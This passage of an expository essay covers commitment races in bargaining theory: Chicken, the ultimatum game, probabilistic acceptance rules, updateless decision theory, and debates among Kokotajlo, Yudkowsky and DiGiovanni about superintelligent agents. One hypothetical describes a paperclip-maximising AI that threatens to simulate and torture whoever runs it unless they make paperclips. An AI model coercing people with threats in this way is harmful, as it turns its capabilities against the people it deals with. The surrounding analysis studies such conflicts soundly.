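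The commenter's solution therefore works only if the equipment stays hidden, but a driver who has left his scanner at home and means to go straight has a reason to tell everyone.

### Refusing to simulate

In acausal bargaining, each agent learns about the other by simulating it, which can mean running a copy of it or just reasoning through what it would do. The commenter thought the objection was even stronger here, because either agent can cut off communication by choosing not to simulate the other. They will play the game only if both expect, based on their priors, to gain from it.

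Kokotajlo disagreed. An agent that declines to simulate the other can't see it, but the other can still see the first agent, and being seen is what lets an agent's commitments influence others. He compared refusing to simulate to putting on a blindfold. It might be a good strategy, but it resembles committing to act on one's prior in the hope that the other agent will notice and adapt.

A game devised by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011 shows why an agent might want to give up its ability to predict. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a description of it. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The program is updateless and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the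 program but knows that it is a superb predictor. So he writes 9, confident that the program will foresee this and write 1, and it does.

One reader of the post compared this with a known oddity of Chicken, that "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses". A driver who is sure God will foresee his choice can go straight, and God has to swerve.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it correctly foresees a driver's choice with probability a and always gives the best response to what it foresees. Going straight is worth 11a − 10 to the driver. Swerving is worth −a, because the predictor goes straight whenever it correctly foresees a swerve. The driver should therefore go straight if a is above five-sixths (about 83%). The post works through a smaller version of the number game in which any accuracy above 50% is enough, since the greedy player there has less to lose.

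The program would do better if it could switch off its predictor and let the human know. Writing 9 would no longer be safe for the human, and an even split would be a natural guess for both. But if the human doesn't know that the predictor is off, he still writes 9, and if the program writes 5, both get nothing. A blindfold has the same limitation that the commenter found in the steering wheel, because it deters a commitment only if the other agent knows about it before committing.

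Doubt about whether the other driver is looking may not deter a driver from committing either. Suppose that with probability q she notices his missing steering wheel and swerves, and that otherwise she goes straight. Throwing out his wheel then gives him an expected payoff of 11q − 10, while swerving gives him −1, so he should throw it out if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. At q = 0.9, throwing it out is his better choice, and it leads to a crash one time in ten.

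Uncertainty can also favour the agent that looks. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) models games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to simulate the other and then always plays a best response. The other player doesn't see whether it has been simulated. Suppose simulation takes 0.09 off the simulating player's payoff in the Chicken table. In one equilibrium, the player with the simulator uses it nine times in eleven and otherwise drives straight without looking, while the other player swerves 99% of the time.

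In this equilibrium the player with the simulator expects 0.89 and the simulated player expects −1. If everyone knew that the simulator was always on, the simulated player would go straight and its opponent would get −1.09 after the deduction for running the simulator. The small chance that the simulator is off removes most of the advantage of being predictable. However, ordinary Chicken's two lopsided equilibria are also equilibria of this game, and in one of them the simulated player goes straight and the other swerves without running the simulator, so the option to simulate in secret helps only if the players reach the first equilibrium.

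Refusing to simulate may also mean giving up gains from cooperation, because an agent that never looks can't make its cooperation conditional on the other's. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) cites work by Caspar Oesterheld, who showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate through simulation. It also cites Capraro and Halpern, who found that cooperation can increase when players are "translucent", meaning that each has some chance of seeing the other depart from an intended strategy.

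### Commitments that are hard to see

Since the 1990s, economists have studied the many cases between a clear view of the other driver and a blindfold. In the standard model of commitment, one player moves first and the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves but made the observation slightly unreliable. He found that even a tiny amount of noise eliminated the first mover's advantage.

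The reasoning applies to equilibria in which nobody randomises. In such an equilibrium the second player already knows what the first will do. If she sees something else, she puts it down to noise and sticks to her plan. The first player knows this, so he can't influence her by choosing differently, and he might as well be moving at the same time. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that if every signal can follow every action, the possible outcomes without randomising are exactly those of the simultaneous-move game.

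In Chicken, this weakens commitment without destroying it. The driver who commits first is sure to win if the other observes him perfectly, but noisy observation allows the same two outcomes as ordinary Chicken. The first driver may still win, because the second expects him to go straight and swerves. But in the other equilibrium, the second driver goes straight whatever she sees, and the first swerves because he knows she will. Removing the steering wheel was supposed to settle which equilibrium the drivers reach, and with noise it no longer does.

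The second of these outcomes requires the driver who ignores what she sees to have been almost certain beforehand that the other driver would swerve. Suppose that her view of the other car is right 99% of the time and that she sees him going straight. This observation is 99 times as likely if he is going straight as if he is swerving. She should swerve if she now thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he is going straight. So she can ignore the observation only if her prior gave him less than about one chance in 892 of going straight, which means she was at least 99.88% sure that he would swerve.

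Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer make this criticism in general terms. They argue that real players are almost never completely certain what an unobserved opponent will do, since they may have doubts about his rationality, preferences or beliefs. As long as some doubt remains and his action matters to them, they will want to look, and he can influence them by committing. They cite Maggi (1999), who found that commitment could recover its value in Bagwell's setting when the first player had private information.

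Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's result also depends on ruling out randomisation. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the perfect-observation outcome when the noise is small, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that selects it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Oechssler and Schlag (2000), by contrast, found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they considered led players to the outcome in which commitment had no value.

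*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves a related result for games with more players. Small noise always preserves at least one outcome that the players could have reached with perfect observation, except when there are special coincidences in the payoffs.

Chicken depends less on these rescues than the game between two firms does. The leading firm's larger output is worth choosing only if the follower sees it and cuts back. In Chicken, going straight is already the best response to a driver who swerves, so the committed driver's win is an equilibrium even if neither driver can see what the other has chosen.

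*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) analyses a game in which the second player can pay to see the first player's move perfectly. However small the price, commitment loses all its value in every equilibrium without randomisation, because the second player won't pay to see a move they already expect. If the price is low enough, there is also an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the full value of commitment.

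This result applies to the argument about hidden equipment because, as Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out, Vardy's game works the same way if the second player decides at the very start whether to look, as long as the first player doesn't see that decision. So the commenter is right that an unseen decision not to look can remove the advantage of committing, but only in the equilibria where the player who doesn't look is already certain of what she would find. A visible decision not to look changes the game, because the first player can react to it.

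Morgan and Vardy (2013) later showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, if looking at the first move has a small cost, payoffs are exactly what they would be if the move were invisible. Commitment regained its value when they assumed that players were less than fully rational.

The value of commitment also depends on what the second player can observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Vardy found that commitment loses its value when the follower can pay to see how hard a rival has tried, but not when she can pay to see how effective the effort was. She can work out a rival's planned effort without looking, but not how well it turned out. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) let the follower choose how precisely to look and found a mixed equilibrium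 in which commitment keeps its full value. The first mover earns more than in the ordinary contest, where the follower sees everything.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude that commitment keeps its value if the other player at least sometimes can't avoid seeing it, or has a reason to look. This limits a blindfold's power to end the race. A driver on an open road can hardly avoid seeing a steering wheel fly out of a window, and a driver who is unsure what the other will do usually wants to know.

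### No deadline except the moment of looking

Even if blindfolds can't stop agents from committing, they might remove the need to hurry. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues this about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Kokotajlo worries that agents will commit before they have thought enough. The post replies that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at others' commitments.

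The post illustrates the danger of looking too soon. In its example, a civilisation with a friendly ASI runs simulations of how its history might have gone. In half of them, an AI that cares only about paperclips takes over the Earth. This AI knows that it may be in a simulation, and it threatens to simulate and torture whoever is running it unless they make paperclips. The civilisation checks the AI's code, finds that the threat is genuine and gives in. Before running the simulations, it should have bound itself never to concede to threats. The AI would then have had nothing to gain by threatening it.

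The other deadline would come if an agent spent so much computing power on its decision that nobody else could simulate it and discover the result. The post treats this as remote, since the others may have computers the size of a galaxy. Neither deadline forces a rational agent to act in "mad haste".

Stories about commitment races often feature an opponent so simple that thinking about it reveals its demand. The post compares such an agent to a rock with an ultimatum. It argues that real agents of this kind would either be powerless or have been built by more intelligent agents, who would be the true bargaining partners. Powerful agents come from complicated processes such as evolution. Others can easily decline to simulate those processes, and so avoid learning what the agent has committed to.

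If two such agents have to divide a pie, each can choose its demand carefully and in private. If each commits to taking 49%, both do well and only 2% of the pie is lost. The post also proposes a penalty for overlapping demands, meant to keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Chicken has no middle course, but the post argues that most bargains do, and that agents can in effect swerve just far enough to miss each other.

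But more time doesn't guarantee compatible demands. The two AGIs with different standards of fairness could have thought for centuries and still preferred different formulas. Agents who don't look at each other may also have no wish to compromise. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 post, describes bargainers who each want nearly the whole pie and race to commit in a way that the other's decision can't influence. A blindfold protects such a bargainer from pressure, but it also keeps them from seeing that the other has done the same.

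It is also hard to say exactly when an agent has looked. In Slepnev's game, the human never simulated the program, but he could tell what it would do from one general fact about it. An agent thinking hard about how to bargain might likewise work out a good deal about its opponents without meaning to. The post's author conceded something like this a day after publishing. The argument assumed that both sides could think clearly and settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough for its threats to have force. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

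Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent has resolved never to yield to an ultimatum. It might as well make an exception for an opponent that committed itself before realising that the agent would do so. Such an opponent was not counting on the agent to yield, so yielding doesn't encourage others like it. The exception seems to have no downside, and it avoids a crash.

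The case for the exception looks strong in Chicken. Suppose a fraction f of opponents have irrevocably committed to going straight, and that meetings with everyone else are worth 0 on average. An agent that never yields expects a payoff of −10f, while one that makes the exception expects −f. Yielding would be a mistake only if it made committed opponents more than ten times as common, and the exception doesn't apply to opponents that committed because they expected the agent to yield.

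But if all sensible agents make this exception, an agent that commits early, without understanding the situation, will win against them. An agent that thinks for longer may realise that others would yield, and so no longer qualify for the exception. Ignorance is again an advantage, as in Kokotajlo's original argument, and the race may return even though clock time doesn't matter.

An agent can't just decide to exploit this exception, since anyone who commits because they understand it no longer qualifies for it. But they could try to hide what they knew, and the agent making the exception would have to tell real ignorance from pretense. Another participant in the discussion argued that if many exploiters disguised themselves as rocks, other agents would grow suspicious of all rocks and refuse them. The author thought this might better explain why races could end fairly, but had become less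 sure that they would.

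## The view that unfair commitments should be met with a risk of crashing

Yudkowsky proposes yielding most of the time to an opponent who has committed to not yielding, but not often enough for anyone to profit from such a commitment. An agent that never yielded would crash into every committed opponent it met, while one that reliably yielded would invite commitments by making them profitable. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get into commitment races. If committing earned less than a fair deal, a sensible opponent would have no reason to do it, and it would no longer matter who committed first.

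Yudkowsky also distrusted the reasoning behind the race because it can imply that the agent with less computing power should win. He had once felt a similar distrust about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other to be rational could do no better than betrayal, and his search for an alternative led to timeless decision theory, an early relative of the updateless approach.

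### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

His example is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A causal reasoner accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. An evidential reasoner also accepts, because the offer has already arrived and refusing it can only be evidence of a worse outcome. A proposer who knows the responder reasons in either of these ways offers $1.

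A responder who refused everything below $5 would remove that incentive, but two people who disagreed by a cent about what was fair would then get nothing. Yudkowsky's responder therefore accepts some unfair offers. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the proposer

6 × (slightly less than 5/6) = slightly less than $5,

and an even split would have earned the full $5. The responder expects about $3.33, which is less than the $4 on offer but much better than nothing.

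In the 2016 reference page *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky suggests a formula for how often to accept an unfair split of $10. A responder offered q dollars, where q is below 5, accepts with probability (5/(10 − q))^1.01. If the exponent were 1, every unfair demand would earn the proposer $5 on average, so the proposer would have no reason to be fair. The extra 0.01 makes larger demands slightly worse for the proposer.

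| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A greedy proposer loses only a few cents. The rule keeps the loss small because an unfair offer may be an honest mistake. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's fiction in which children learn the rule, and their teachers stress that it is meant to ensure nobody gains by distorting their own idea of what is fair, not to retaliate.

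The rule also protects proposers. If someone programs a robot to refuse anything below $9, Yudkowsky thinks the proposer should offer it $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that building such robots isn't profitable.

In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes trying something similar at work. Before his annual review, he told his boss that he would stay with a probability of 100% if he got the top rating, 90% if he got an average one, 70% if he got a below-average one and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He worked in risk analytics, and one reader warned that in most other workplaces this would permanently damage trust.

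### The same rule in Chicken

A driver in Chicken can't swerve halfway, but can swerve with some probability. Mutual swerving and a shared coin both give each driver 0 on average, so 0 is a natural fair payoff. Suppose one driver has visibly committed to going straight, and the other, the enforcer, responds by going straight with probability r. The committed driver then expects

(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−10) = 1 − 11r.

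This is below 0 when r is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The enforcer expects

(1 − r) × (−1) + r × (−10) = −1 − 9r,

which is about −1.82 when r is just above 1/11. Always yielding would give −1. Enforcement therefore costs about 0.82 each time the enforcer meets a committed driver, and roughly one such meeting in eleven ends in a crash.

A worse crash only slightly increases the enforcer's expected loss from following the rule. If a crash loses each driver c points, the enforcer needs to go straight with a probability just above 1/(c + 1), and expects a payoff of about −2c/(c + 1). With c at 1,000, about one meeting in a thousand ends in a crash and the enforcer expects almost exactly −2. However bad the crash is, the enforcer's expected loss is never much more than twice the loss from yielding, provided the enforcer knows how bad the crash would be for the other driver.

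Whether enforcement is worthwhile depends on how many commitments it prevents. Suppose a fraction u of the drivers who would commit against someone who yields would also commit against an enforcer. For each driver who would commit against someone who yields, an agent loses 1 by yielding and about 1.82u on average by enforcing. The agent loses less by enforcing if u is below 0.55, so enforcement must deter at least 45% of these drivers. An agent that never yields would have to deter 90%.

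The enforcer suffers only when deterrence has failed, and by then going straight cannot help in the present encounter. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a castaway enslaved by a neighbour who has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The castaway escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats and making this obvious. But one day the neighbour forgets and threatens to blow up the island unless the castaway hands over a coconut. The castaway refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to refuse the coconut. Under Yudkowsky's rule the castaway would usually hand it over, so such accidents would be rarer, but the rule still requires him to risk one.

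### Opponents who don't respond to the rule

All this assumes that drivers decide whether to commit based on what the enforcer will do. Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, questions this assumption in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents do the same, or if the opponent chooses its policy as a best response to the agent's own. The first condition would seem to require capable agents to converge on one way of deciding.

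DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the opponent will do so. The enforcer has avoided adjusting its policy to the opponent's because an agent that adjusts can be exploited, and the opponent can reason the same way. If the opponent expects many agents to comply with an unchangeable demand, it may make a large one and refuse to consider how they will respond.

Suppose driver A chooses between yielding to committed drivers and enforcing with r = 10%, and driver B chooses whether to commit. If B doesn't commit, both get 0.

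| | B commits | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A enforces | −1.9, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

B does best to hold back if it expects A to enforce, and A does best to yield if it expects B to commit regardless. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each driver prefers a different one. The rule was meant to make it irrelevant who commits first, but A's policy deters B only if B treats that policy as fixed. If each driver treats its own policy as fixed and expects the other to adapt, A enforces, B commits, and they crash one time in ten.

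B doesn't have to be very confident that A will yield to risk committing. If B thinks A will yield with probability y, committing has an expected payoff of 1.1y − 0.1, which is positive when y is above 1/11. A could respond by going straight more often, but this soon makes A's own expected payoff much worse. If half of all drivers yield and B can't tell which ones, the rest must go straight more than 18% of the time to deter B, and each expects a payoff of about −2.64 against a committed driver. If more than ten drivers in eleven yield, even a certain crash with the rest won't deter B.

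Yudkowsky recognises the problem of agents who give in too easily, whom he calls doves. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%. The offer then earns the proposer $4.90 on average. But if more than one responder in 14 is a dove who accepts it 90% of the time, the proposer does better by offering $3 than by splitting evenly. Under the gentler formula in the table, slightly more than one such dove in 80 would be enough.

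He suggests that this may be why people punish low offers more harshly than his formula requires. In one set of experiments he cites, people accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers, so a proposer who kept $7 would earn $3.15 on average. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking seem to have accepted about 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer who kept $6 would have earned $5.52 on average, more than the $5 from an even split. These people punished very unfair offers but still let proposers profit from slightly unfair ones.

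The opponent may also have committed before learning of the rule. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who hears the responder's acceptance probabilities and replies that he has already committed to offering one-fifth, having chosen that offer before he knew whom he would face. The responder must then decide whether to carry out a policy that can no longer influence this proposer. The reader also thought that a chance of acceptance might encourage overconfident proposers to risk an unfair offer, whereas refusing all such offers would not.

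In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, another commenter described an opponent that reverses the rule by checking which standard of fairness an agent enforces and punishing the agent according to how far that standard is from the opponent's. An agent that adapted to this opponent would take on its standard. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. If an opponent tried, he would refuse any offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was. The commenter pointed out that whoever refuses the last dollar also loses it. He added that the wish not to reward sophistication is an idea of fairness, which other capable agents might not share.

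DiGiovanni also doubts the analogy with the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, and need only a way to commit to cooperating if the other does too. In Chicken, they disagree about which of the good outcomes to choose. Greater intelligence might help agents carry out a plan they both want without helping them agree on one.

He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand. But he objects to the confidence that capable agents will always avoid disaster this way. Yudkowsky has since agreed with Dai that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution would need, without knowing how to derive one from first principles.

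### Successively worse counter-offers

Enforcement is riskier when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, as the two AGIs with different bargaining formulas did. Yudkowsky had proposed a way to limit the damage in a 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his proposal, an agent should accept less than what it considers its fair share only if the other side also gets less than what the agent considers their fair share.

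In his example, two players could get 12 each by cooperating or 8 each if they fail to agree. The first player thinks (12, 12) is fair, while the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first player accepted (11, 13), others would have a reason to adopt similarly slanted standards. But the first player can safely accept (10, 11), because the second then gets less than the 12 it would have got by agreeing to (12, 12). The second player can accept it for the same reason, since the first gets less than the 11 it would have got from (11, 13). Both still get more than 8.

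To find such a deal, each player prepares a list of increasingly poor offers, starting with the one it considers fair. Yudkowsky's list begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Each step lowers the payoff of the player making the offer by 2 and the other player's by 1. Suppose the second player starts from (96, 104) and concedes at the same rate, so its list continues (95, 102), (94, 100), (93, 98). After four steps, both lists reach (92, 96), and the players can agree.

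The second player would have got 100 by accepting the first player's standard, so it lost 4 by using a slanted one. If it had started from (92, 108), the lists would have met at (84, 92), and it would have lost 8. Exaggerating against a fixed list therefore hurts the player who does it, although it hurts the first player even more. Deterrence also depends on the other side's alternatives. Yudkowsky notes that a smaller deal on slightly unfair terms does not deter someone who can make the same deal again with somebody else.

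Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each player should get what the other considers fair for them. In this example, they would get 96 and 100, so both would do better than at (92, 96). But the second player would get 100 however much it claimed, so it could threaten to reduce the first player's payoff by claiming more, without lowering its own. Players would also gain from exaggerating what is fair if even a few agents accepted the inflated standard. Yudkowsky therefore wanted each step away from fairness to leave the other side worse off. A 2017 post, *Cooperative Oracles*, generalised the idea to games with any number of players, each with a set of outcomes in which they don't feel exploited.

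DiGiovanni accepts that if both sides use this scheme, they avoid conflict without rewarding larger demands, but he objects that one side may refuse to take part. He imagines two AIs, "Friendly", which shares human values, and "Clippy", which does not. Clippy opts out because it is very confident that Friendly would back down without the scheme, and a conflict wouldn't be especially bad for Clippy anyway. It also worries that if it joined, Friendly would know that the worst conflict had been ruled out and would demand more.

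DiGiovanni gives no figures, but Clippy could prefer to opt out of the scheme without being nearly certain that Friendly will back down. Suppose Clippy expects to get 60 under the scheme. Outside it, Clippy can demand 80, which it gets if Friendly backs down, but a conflict would leave it with the equivalent of 20. If Friendly backs down with probability y, opting out is worth 80y + 20(1 − y), which is more than 60 when y is above two-thirds. If Friendly doesn't back down, they fight, even though a scheme available to both would have prevented it.

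Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than if it opts out. DiGiovanni thinks this might work, but that Friendly would struggle to prove it is keeping the promise. Clippy can see what Friendly demands, but also has to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had chosen otherwise. He suspects Clippy is wrong to be so confident, but thinks this needs a separate argument.

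### A penalty for overlapping claims

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a scheme for agents that commit without looking at each other. Each claims a share of a pie and commits to a penalty if the claims overlap. If both claim 51%, each first destroys whatever the other has above the 49% it left for them. It then destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

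The second penalty feeds on itself, because each side's losses lead it to destroy more of the other's share. Both fall from 50% to 49%, then to 48%, then to 47.5%, and so on. If x is the share that each finally keeps,

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x = 47.

The claims overlapped by 2%, and the penalties destroyed 6% of the pie.

The first penalty alone would not discourage greed. An agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%. If it met someone who claimed 51% instead, it would still keep 49%, as much as it could have got with any smaller claim. Armstrong's proposal has the same flaw, and the second penalty corrects it. If both sides apply the full rule, the agent that claimed 70% keeps 28%, when it could have got 49% by claiming 49%. Claiming 70% is therefore worthwhile only if the agent meets someone who asks for 30% at least half the time.

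The more modest agent does even worse in that encounter and keeps only 9%. Even equally greedy agents lose much of what they claim when their claims overlap heavily. If both claim s per cent, each keeps 200 − 3s per cent, and nothing is left once both claims reach two-thirds. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Under the penalty rule, each would keep 20%.

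The April 2025 post argues that superintelligent agents would predict each other's biases well enough to keep overlaps small. After finding the flaw in its argument about not looking, its author claimed only that the penalty would limit the damage from a small overlap. Even this requires that both sides adopted such a penalty before they met, and an agent that had simply committed to fight for its 51% would not have done so.

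### Punishing the decision to become immovable

In the discussion of the April 2025 post, one participant defended enforcement against the objection that it is pointless to punish something that can't respond. The participant argued that a refusal is directed at whoever decided to become immovable. If an agent irreversibly commits itself to an ultimatum, refusing the ultimatum makes that decision unprofitable, even though the agent can no longer change its mind.

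People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites experiments on the ultimatum game in which responders were far more likely to accept $2 if they knew that the proposer could not have offered more, apparently because they were responding to the proposer's choice as well as the amount. His own rule also applies to a robot that somebody designed to be greedy, but not to a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. By the same reasoning, a driver should swerve for a boulder, since nobody put it there to make drivers swerve.

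The answer works only if the earlier decision depended on how others would respond to it. Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that expected refusal and was deterred. DiGiovanni's opponent decided without considering the refusal, and punishing that decision afterwards doesn't undo it. The April 2025 post at first held that a simple agent could not take account of a far more complex one, but later allowed that a complex agent's decisions might consist of simpler rules, some of which a simple agent could anticipate. If so, a policy of refusal might deter even opponents that can't simulate the agent following it.

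Kokotajlo offered a more general defence, an agent that maximises expected utility but has a constraint against being exploited. The agent asks of each action it considers, "would this constitute me being exploited?", and rejects those that clearly fail this test. A clever adversary might find a form of exploitation that the test misses, and a crude test might make the agent reject good deals. Kokotajlo thought these problems might be manageable. For example, if an adversary found a deal by searching a simulation of the agent for loopholes, the agent could count that deal as exploitation. The agent could also revise the test as it learned more, while applying the existing test to its own reasoning so that nobody could talk it into becoming exploitable.

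DiGiovanni replied that the constraint protects the agent only if would-be exploiters respond to it. They might instead adopt a mirror-image constraint against compromising, because they fear losing bargaining power if they give way. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation, by definition, benefits the exploiter, so an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them. It can still be badly hurt. In Chicken, if a committed driver crashes into someone who never yields, the committed driver gains nothing and both lose 10.

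DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo largely agreed once they had distinguished being exploited from being harmed. DiGiovanni said that an opponent that does harm without benefiting is not necessarily stupid, since it may be carrying out a commitment that looked worthwhile at the time. He thought such commitments would probably be rare, because only an agent with unusually little to lose would make them. Kokotajlo accepted that both fair and exploitative agents have a reason to commit first. He suspected that various asymmetries favour the fair ones, but was not confident that these asymmetries are strong enough to solve the problem.

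## The view that agents can decide as if they had committed earlier

An agent seems to gain by committing before others do, whether it means to exploit them or to punish exploiters. An updateless agent might get the same advantage without hurrying. When it meets another driver at the bridge, it can work out what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand and then do that, so it never has to choose a commitment while it is still ignorant. Some people conclude that highly capable AIs won't have trouble with commitment races, because they will be updateless.

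### Paying after the coin has landed

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows how this kind of agent behaves. A stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the player $1,000, but only if he predicts that the player would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

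0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. A player who could bind himself to paying would do so. But once the coin has landed heads, a causal or evidential reasoner who isn't bound keeps his $100, because he knows that he has missed the $1,000. An updateless player pays even though he never promised to, since paying belongs to the policy that looked best before the toss. In Chicken, the equivalent is crashing into a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel.

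Such a policy can require the player to pay more than once for the same coin toss. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a 2024 post, the predictor comes back a week later and asks for money again. The player has known for a week that the coin landed heads, but his prior still gives even odds, so he has the same reason to pay as before.

### The argument that updateless agents need not race

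One commenter told Kokotajlo that updateless decision theory lets an agent travel back in logical time, so it doesn't need to make commitments early in life, when it is less intelligent. On this view, the agent can figure things out as it goes and still get the benefit of having committed early. The commenter acknowledged that the agent might have to make one commitment, to becoming updateless, and that others might find it harder to see what it would do.

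Another commenter went further and argued that updateless agents should never enter a race. A race occurs only if every agent would be worse off for learning what the others have committed to, so each hurries to commit before it learns something that would deter it. But an agent can always do what it would have done without the information, so information should never hurt it. If an agent notices that it wants to avoid learning a fact, it has found a fact that it would handle badly, and it can correct its policy in advance.

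In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever he sees that the other driver's steering wheel is missing has a reason to wear a blindfold. An updateless driver can look, because seeing the missing wheel doesn't oblige him to swerve. The commenter expected an updateless driver to go straight often enough to make the other driver regret trying to bully him, much as Yudkowsky's rule recommends.

Kokotajlo was already wary of this reply in *The Commitment Races problem*, where he recalls that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad that he couldn't actually bind himself. He later explained that the agent is supposed to ask what it would have committed to earlier, with its present intelligence, but that it isn't clear how much of its present knowledge the imagined earlier self should have. If the earlier self knows that people are likely to threaten it,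 it may decide to give in, and the agent is a coward again. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that look stupid in retrospect. Kokotajlo recalled several ways of deciding how much it should know, and thought that they all gave it either too much knowledge or too little.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), studied this difficulty with a version of Chicken. A predictor moves first and either swerves or "dares", which means going straight. A driver called Alice sees the move and then makes her own. The predictor foresees perfectly how she would respond to each move, and chooses whichever is better for itself. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it dares, and −10 if they crash. (A win was worth 1 in the earlier table.)

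The predictor's move depends on what Alice would do if she saw it dare. If she would swerve, the predictor dares and she gets −1. If she would dare too, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Her best policy is therefore to dare whatever she sees. Alice moves first in logical time, even though the predictor moves first by the clock. A driver who decides only after seeing the predictor dare can't carry out this policy, because at that point swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10. The predictor dares because it expects her to swerve.

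Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, which dares whatever Alice's policy is. Let p be the probability that Alice's prior gives to meeting one. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both kinds dare and she gets −1 for certain. Always daring is better when p is below 1/10. If a win were worth 1, as in the earlier table, the threshold would be 2/11, or about 18%.

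At p = 5%, always daring has an expected payoff of −0.5. But in one meeting out of twenty, Alice sees the predictor dare. She can be certain that this predictor is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved, yet she still dares and crashes. Judged by her prior, this is the right choice, because the same policy wins her the other nineteen meetings.

### A possibility Alice had not thought of

Suppose it never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare, sure the predictor will swerve, but then it dares. She realises only after this that crazy predictors may exist.

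Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth. Alice has discovered a possibility that her prior left out, whereas ordinary learning only shifts probability among possibilities a person already had in mind. It is therefore unclear what following her prior now means. She could be closed-minded, ignore the discovery and keep to her plan, in which case she crashes. Or she could be open-minded and ask what prior she should have started with if she had known about crazy predictors. She would then follow the best policy by that revised prior, as far as her past actions allow.

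In a deliberately unrealistic example, Alice gives every kind of predictor the same probability, so p is 1/2. Always daring is then worth −5, so she swerves. A more careful Alice would think about the evolutionary processes that shape how her opponents reason. If she concluded that p was below 1/10, she would dare, as a closed-minded Alice would.

A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If it swerves, she never thinks of crazy predictors, and she goes straight. If it goes straight, she does think of them, and she swerves. The predictor therefore goes straight and wins, although it would have swerved if Alice had been closed-minded.

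Macé and colleagues also describe an agent that revises its policy only if doing so wouldn't make it exploitable in this way. In this game, that agent keeps daring, and normal predictors leave it alone. But once it learns about crazy predictors, it no longer thinks daring is the best policy.

| When the predictor dares | Payoff against a normal predictor | Payoff against a crazy predictor | Average if half are crazy | Average if 2% are crazy |
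|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps daring | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.2 |
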